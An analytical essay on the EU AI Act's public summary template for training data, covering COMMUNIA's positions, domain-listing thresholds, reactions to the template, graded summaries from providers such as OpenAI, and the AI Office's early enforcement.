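The template provides even less detail about licences. A provider with an exclusive contract for a major newspaper archive could tick the same two boxes as one with a small non-exclusive contract for recipes.

On scraped domains, by contrast, the template requires providers to name the top 10% by size, a threshold COMMUNIA had not asked for. This is twice the blueprint's 5%, and providers had opposed naming any domains at all. COMMUNIA and the blueprint had both called for a "weighted" list, but neither specified how to show the weights. The template uses size to select the domains, but providers don't have to state the sizes or put the domains in order. A newspaper can therefore learn that it is in the top 10%, but not whether it supplied a thousand articles or a million.

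### An illustrative example with one million domains

Suppose a provider scraped text from one million domains with its own crawler and used all of it for training. The figures are invented, but the thresholds come from the template and the blueprint by Warso and colleagues.

| Rule | Domains named | Domains left out |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, top 5% | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| Blueprint, top 100,000 | 100,000 | 900,000 |
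| Template, ordinary provider | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Template, small or medium-sized firm | 1,000 | 999,000 |

At this size, the template requires as many domains as the longer of the blueprint's two lists. For a crawl of four million domains, a provider would have to list 400,000 under the template and either 200,000 or 100,000 under the blueprint. For a crawl of 200,000 domains, it would have to list 20,000 under the template and either 10,000 or 100,000 under the blueprint. The template therefore requires a longer list than the blueprint for the largest crawls, unless the provider is a small firm, but it may require a shorter one for smaller crawls.

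If the provider also scraped images, the blueprint would require a separate list for them, so an illustrator's website would be ranked only against other sources of images. Under the template, it might be ranked against sources of every kind. Its rank would also depend on how the provider measures size. A portfolio of large image files may outrank a blog with thousands of posts if the provider counts bytes, but not if the provider counts pages.

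Suppose her site is on the list, her robots.txt file has barred AI crawlers since March, and the provider reports that it scraped from June to September and respected robots.txt. She has good reason to challenge the provider's account, because these statements are hard to reconcile. If the reported period is January to September, her grounds are much weaker, since the template does not require a date for each site.

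Her small site is more likely to be among the 900,000 that the provider leaves out, so she can't tell from its absence whether the provider copied it. She can still learn the crawler's name and look for it in her server logs, if she has kept them. A match would show that the crawler visited, but not that the provider trained on what it found. If her pictures are on a large portfolio platform, she may find the platform on the list, but the list gives only domain names such as "example.com", not individual pages or works.

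She can then use the voluntary mechanism and ask the provider directly. If it refuses, the Commission points to Article 8 of the EU's directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, under which a court can order a company to disclose information. But that article applies in the context of infringement proceedings, so she would have to start proceedings before getting the information she needs to judge whether she has grounds for them.

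## How did COMMUNIA and others respond, and what have the summaries shown?

COMMUNIA published *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* on 21 July 2025, three days before the template came out. It objected that the Code no longer committed providers to telling the public how they comply with copyright law. It thought such commitments would support the opt-out better than the Act's duty "to simply disclose a summary of the AI training data".

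Under the second draft of the Code, signatories would have published a summary of their copyright policy and adequate information about how they identify and respect opt-outs. The experts drafting the Code weakened both commitments in March 2025. Companies would only be encouraged to publish the policy summary, and they would take "reasonable measures" to let affected rightholders obtain the information about opt-outs, by publishing it or by other means. The final version kept this approach.

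A rightholder who asks may still get an answer, but researchers and users' groups have no similar way to get one, and no one can easily compare what different companies say. The illustrator would also have to guess which companies to ask. However, COMMUNIA had itself pointed out in April that a voluntary code can include only what providers are willing to sign. If the drafters had kept the stronger commitments, they might have lost signatories.

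The drafters also deleted a commitment to check datasets obtained from third parties. But COMMUNIA was pleased that they had strengthened the commitment to honour opt-out signals other than robots.txt, including metadata attached to individual files.

The template then restored part of what the Code had lost, since every provider has to describe publicly which opt-out protocols it honours.

### No known COMMUNIA statement on the final template

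COMMUNIA does not appear to have published any statement on the final template. On Bluesky, COMMUNIA (2025) promoted its post about the Code on 22 July, and over the next four months posted about e-book lending, research rights and museums, but not the template. In its summary of the year's work, COMMUNIA listed the Code, amendments to a European Parliament report and a paper on AI-generated outputs. Open Future commented on the template, but not on COMMUNIA's behalf.

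COMMUNIA's *Submission to the Call for Evidence* (2026), thirteen pages on the future of EU copyright law, does not mention the template either. COMMUNIA instead asked for a fund to support libraries, scientific repositories, Wikipedia and similar projects. The money would come from a levy on commercial AI systems that operate in the EU and have been trained on publicly available information. The aim would not be "to compensate for individual acts of copying".

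This proposal depends much less on disclosure than the opt-out does. To charge the levy, an authority does not need to know which websites a company used, only that it trained on public information, which the large providers readily admit. But COMMUNIA has not given up on the opt-out. In the same submission, it asked the EU to confirm that Articles 3 and 4 cover AI training. Under Article 4, creators would still need some way to check that companies respect their opt-outs.

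### Parliament's report and the presumption of use

COMMUNIA said more about training data in its posts on an own-initiative report by the German MEP Axel Voss. Parliament can use such a report to urge the Commission to act, but not to change the law. Voss's first draft, from mid-2025, called for an itemised list of every copyrighted work used in training. If a provider did not disclose everything, the law would presume that it had used the works in question, and the provider would not be allowed to prove otherwise.

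In *A first look into the JURI draft report on copyright and AI*, Nobre and Nielbock responded for COMMUNIA that an itemised list did not seem "proportionate, realistic or practical", almost the same words COMMUNIA had used to praise its own proposal in 2024. They wanted Parliament to call for public commitments on opt-out compliance instead. They described a presumption of use as "a reasonable demand". They thought something other than a missing itemised list should trigger it, but did not say what.

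By January 2026, a compromise text let providers rebut the presumption by proving that they had not used a work. COMMUNIA's *INI on copyright and generative AI* called this "more reasonable" but called the transparency demands "unimplementable", largely because of the quantity of data, an argument COMMUNIA had also made in 2023. COMMUNIA also opposed detailed records of the pages a system consults while answering questions, which it thought would raise privacy concerns without a clear public benefit. It recommended that the committee reject the report because it thought the text disregarded existing law and created more uncertainty than it resolved. It called a proposed new right for press and news media the most problematic addition.

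Parliament adopted the report on 10 March 2026. In *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright*, COMMUNIA again welcomed the rebuttable presumption but found the overall outcome disappointing.

The presumption could help the illustrator more than most fields in the template. At present she has to show that a provider copied her pictures, but the provider holds nearly all the evidence. Under the presumption, she would only have to show that the provider's disclosure was incomplete. The provider would then have to prove that it had not used her pictures. If she won, the provider would also pay her reasonable legal costs.

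But the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) ties the presumption to the resolution's own transparency demands, which include the itemised list. If COMMUNIA is right that nobody can produce such a list, no provider will meet those demands and the presumption will always apply. COMMUNIA attacked the list and welcomed the presumption without addressing this connection. Its earlier idea of a different trigger would have avoided the problem. One obvious trigger would be a provider's failure to complete a mandatory field of the template.

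In the resolution, Parliament also took the view that the mere identity of third-party content used by AI companies is not a trade secret, and it asked the European Commission to keep improving the template. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the Commission promised to monitor how the template works and to review it if necessary. It also said it would explore "complementary mechanisms" to help rightholders get the information they need, but it made no promise about a presumption.

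### Other reactions to the template

Open Future and a large coalition of rightholders responded on 30 July 2025, six days after publication. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), Open Future credited the blueprint with shaping the template's list of legitimate interests, its coverage of all training stages and its categories of sources. But it thought the AI Office had given in to industry lobbying on the level of detail. It predicted that requests for "general descriptions" would produce boilerplate, such as a statement that the company had used appropriate, state-of-the-art filters. It also warned that providers might present new models as updates of old ones to delay their summaries until August 2027.

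The rightholders were angrier. In News Media Europe's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), organisations of authors, performers, publishers and producers said the template would not deliver "sufficient" transparency and asked the Commission to revisit the whole package, including the Code. They called the outcome a "missed opportunity", as COMMUNIA had called the Code nine days earlier. But COMMUNIA wanted companies to show that they respect opt-outs, while the coalition wanted an end to what it called "wholesale unlicensed use" of its members' works.

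AI companies said less in public. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv in January 2026 that they were still working to understand the requirements. In June, the industry association behind one of the rival templates asked the EU to preserve its existing copyright rules, which CCIA Europe's *Refocusing the EU copyright framework on its core purposes* (2026) calls "delicately balanced".

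Creative Commons signed the 2023 statement with COMMUNIA. Its *Key Issues* (2026), dated 19 October, calls for best practices for implementing the template and for an EU registry of opt-outs. Creative Commons also complained that existing tools such as robots.txt are not respected.

### The first summaries

For the first few months, the largest providers published no summaries. In December 2025, Open Future looked at three model families released since the duty took effect: OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3 series. Its *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reproduces everything the companies had disclosed about the training data, which was one short passage each. OpenAI, for example, mentioned public information from the internet and information from partners, users and human trainers. All three companies had signed the Code of Practice.

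In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries from these companies and from Anthropic, Meta and xAI, and found none. They then searched an index of open-source models. In total they found four summaries, plus a similar document for Phi-4 that Microsoft had not labelled as a public summary.

They judged each document on transparency (clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness) and usefulness (accessibility and comprehension). They broke these six criteria into 242 questions, 46 of them about scraped data. Each answer earned a full point, half a point or nothing, and important questions counted for more. One researcher scored each document and a second checked the scores.

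| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

The documents show why there is a gap between Phi-4 and the others. When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft replied that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. The Swiss AI Initiative completed every field and marked those that did not apply. SpeakLeash lost points because it referred readers to separate papers for details of its public datasets.

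The scores measure how well a provider completed the form, not exactly how much the public learned. The researchers skipped questions that did not apply, so Bria AI, which trained only on licensed data, scored well even though the template requires very little information about such data. They also could not compare the answers with the actual training data. Four good summaries from small or open projects do not prove that a large company could disclose as much without losing anything, because a project that already publishes its datasets reveals little more by naming them.

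### What the large providers disclosed

The large providers began to publish summaries around the time the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, reported on the state of the summaries as of 7 August in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It gave them average grades of C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

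The lab's most important finding was that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most said they had used Common Crawl but not which of its dated versions. With that detail, the illustrator could have checked whether that version included her site. Some providers, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers. The lab also found many summaries hard to locate. OpenAI had put its own on a general help page about the AI Act rather than with its model documentation.

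By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had counted 80 summaries and graded 64 of them. It also listed 46 models that, in its preliminary view, should have had a summary but did not. In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese provider it had found with a summary, but by December Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek had them too. All the graded OpenAI summaries got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Google's summaries got C+ and C, Meta's C and D+, and Mistral's C for both. One summary from the French company Pleias got A+ for both.

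These grades come from people who favour more disclosure, and one of the method's three authors had co-written the blueprint. But anyone can check the main complaint by reading a summary. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began and more than seven months after the model's release in the EU.

| Subject | OpenAI's answer |
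|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets | Text from Common Crawl, no version given |
| Commercial licences | "Other", with a note about broad partnerships |
| Private datasets from other third parties | None named |
| Crawler | GPTBot |
| Period of scraping | About 2018 to August 2025 |
| Main domains scraped | Categories, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals" |
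| Opt-outs | Crawler "designed to respect" robots.txt |
| Illegal content | Measures that "may include" automated filtering |

OpenAI's answer on domains is the weakest. The template requires providers to list the top 10% of domain names, as the Commission repeated in its reply to Parliament, but OpenAI listed none. The dispute over 5% versus 10%, and Open Future's worry about how providers would rank text against video, therefore made no difference to this summary.

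OpenAI said it had also used public datasets of images, video and audio, but named none of them. The template allows this only if no single dataset exceeded 3% of the public data of its type, which would require at least 34 datasets for each type. OpenAI did not say whether it used that many, so its answer may be correct, but readers cannot check it.

The illustrator learns the crawler's name and that OpenAI says it obeys robots.txt. But if she opted out in March 2025, she cannot tell whether OpenAI visited her site before or after, because the summary gives a scraping period of more than seven years that includes that date. If her pictures are on other people's sites and she relies on metadata in the files, the summary is even less useful to her, since robots.txt is the only opt-out protocol OpenAI named. The Code commits signatories such as OpenAI to honour other suitable protocols too,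 and COMMUNIA had wanted them to publish this kind of information about the protocols they follow.

OpenAI's answer on illegal content is close to the boilerplate that Open Future predicted a year earlier. The words "may include" leave open whether the company applied any particular filter to this model.

OpenAI gave categories where the template calls for names, without offering a reason or citing trade secrets anywhere in the document. This makes the secrecy argument hard to test, because the AI Office or a court has no claim to examine. Open Future had argued in December that proper summaries would reveal no trade secrets, since all the large developers train on roughly the same public data and their lists of top domains would be nearly identical. If so, a list would be of little use to a competitor, but this is a guess until at least two large providers publish theirs.

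Providers may also be worried about lawsuits. The AI Accountability Lab noted that the summaries did not mention any of the data sources at issue in current cases over AI training. Reddit, for instance, sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and the lab found no information about scraped domains in Anthropic's summaries. A domain list could be useful evidence for a claimant even if it were useless to a competitor. That would explain the companies' reluctance, but it hardly justifies withholding the list, since recital 107 says the summary should help rightholders enforce their rights.

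### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now impose fines, and Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that it can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the EU market. It took a milder first step on 24 August, when the AI Office sent providers formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, described the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The Office has also opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers.

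Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. If a company ignores a formal request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for not replying.

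A request for information is not a finding that anyone has broken the law. Virkkunen's description covers companies that published nothing or did not reply, but it less clearly covers a company that published a form with categories where the domain names should be. Whether the AI Office will accept an answer like OpenAI's matters a good deal to the illustrator.
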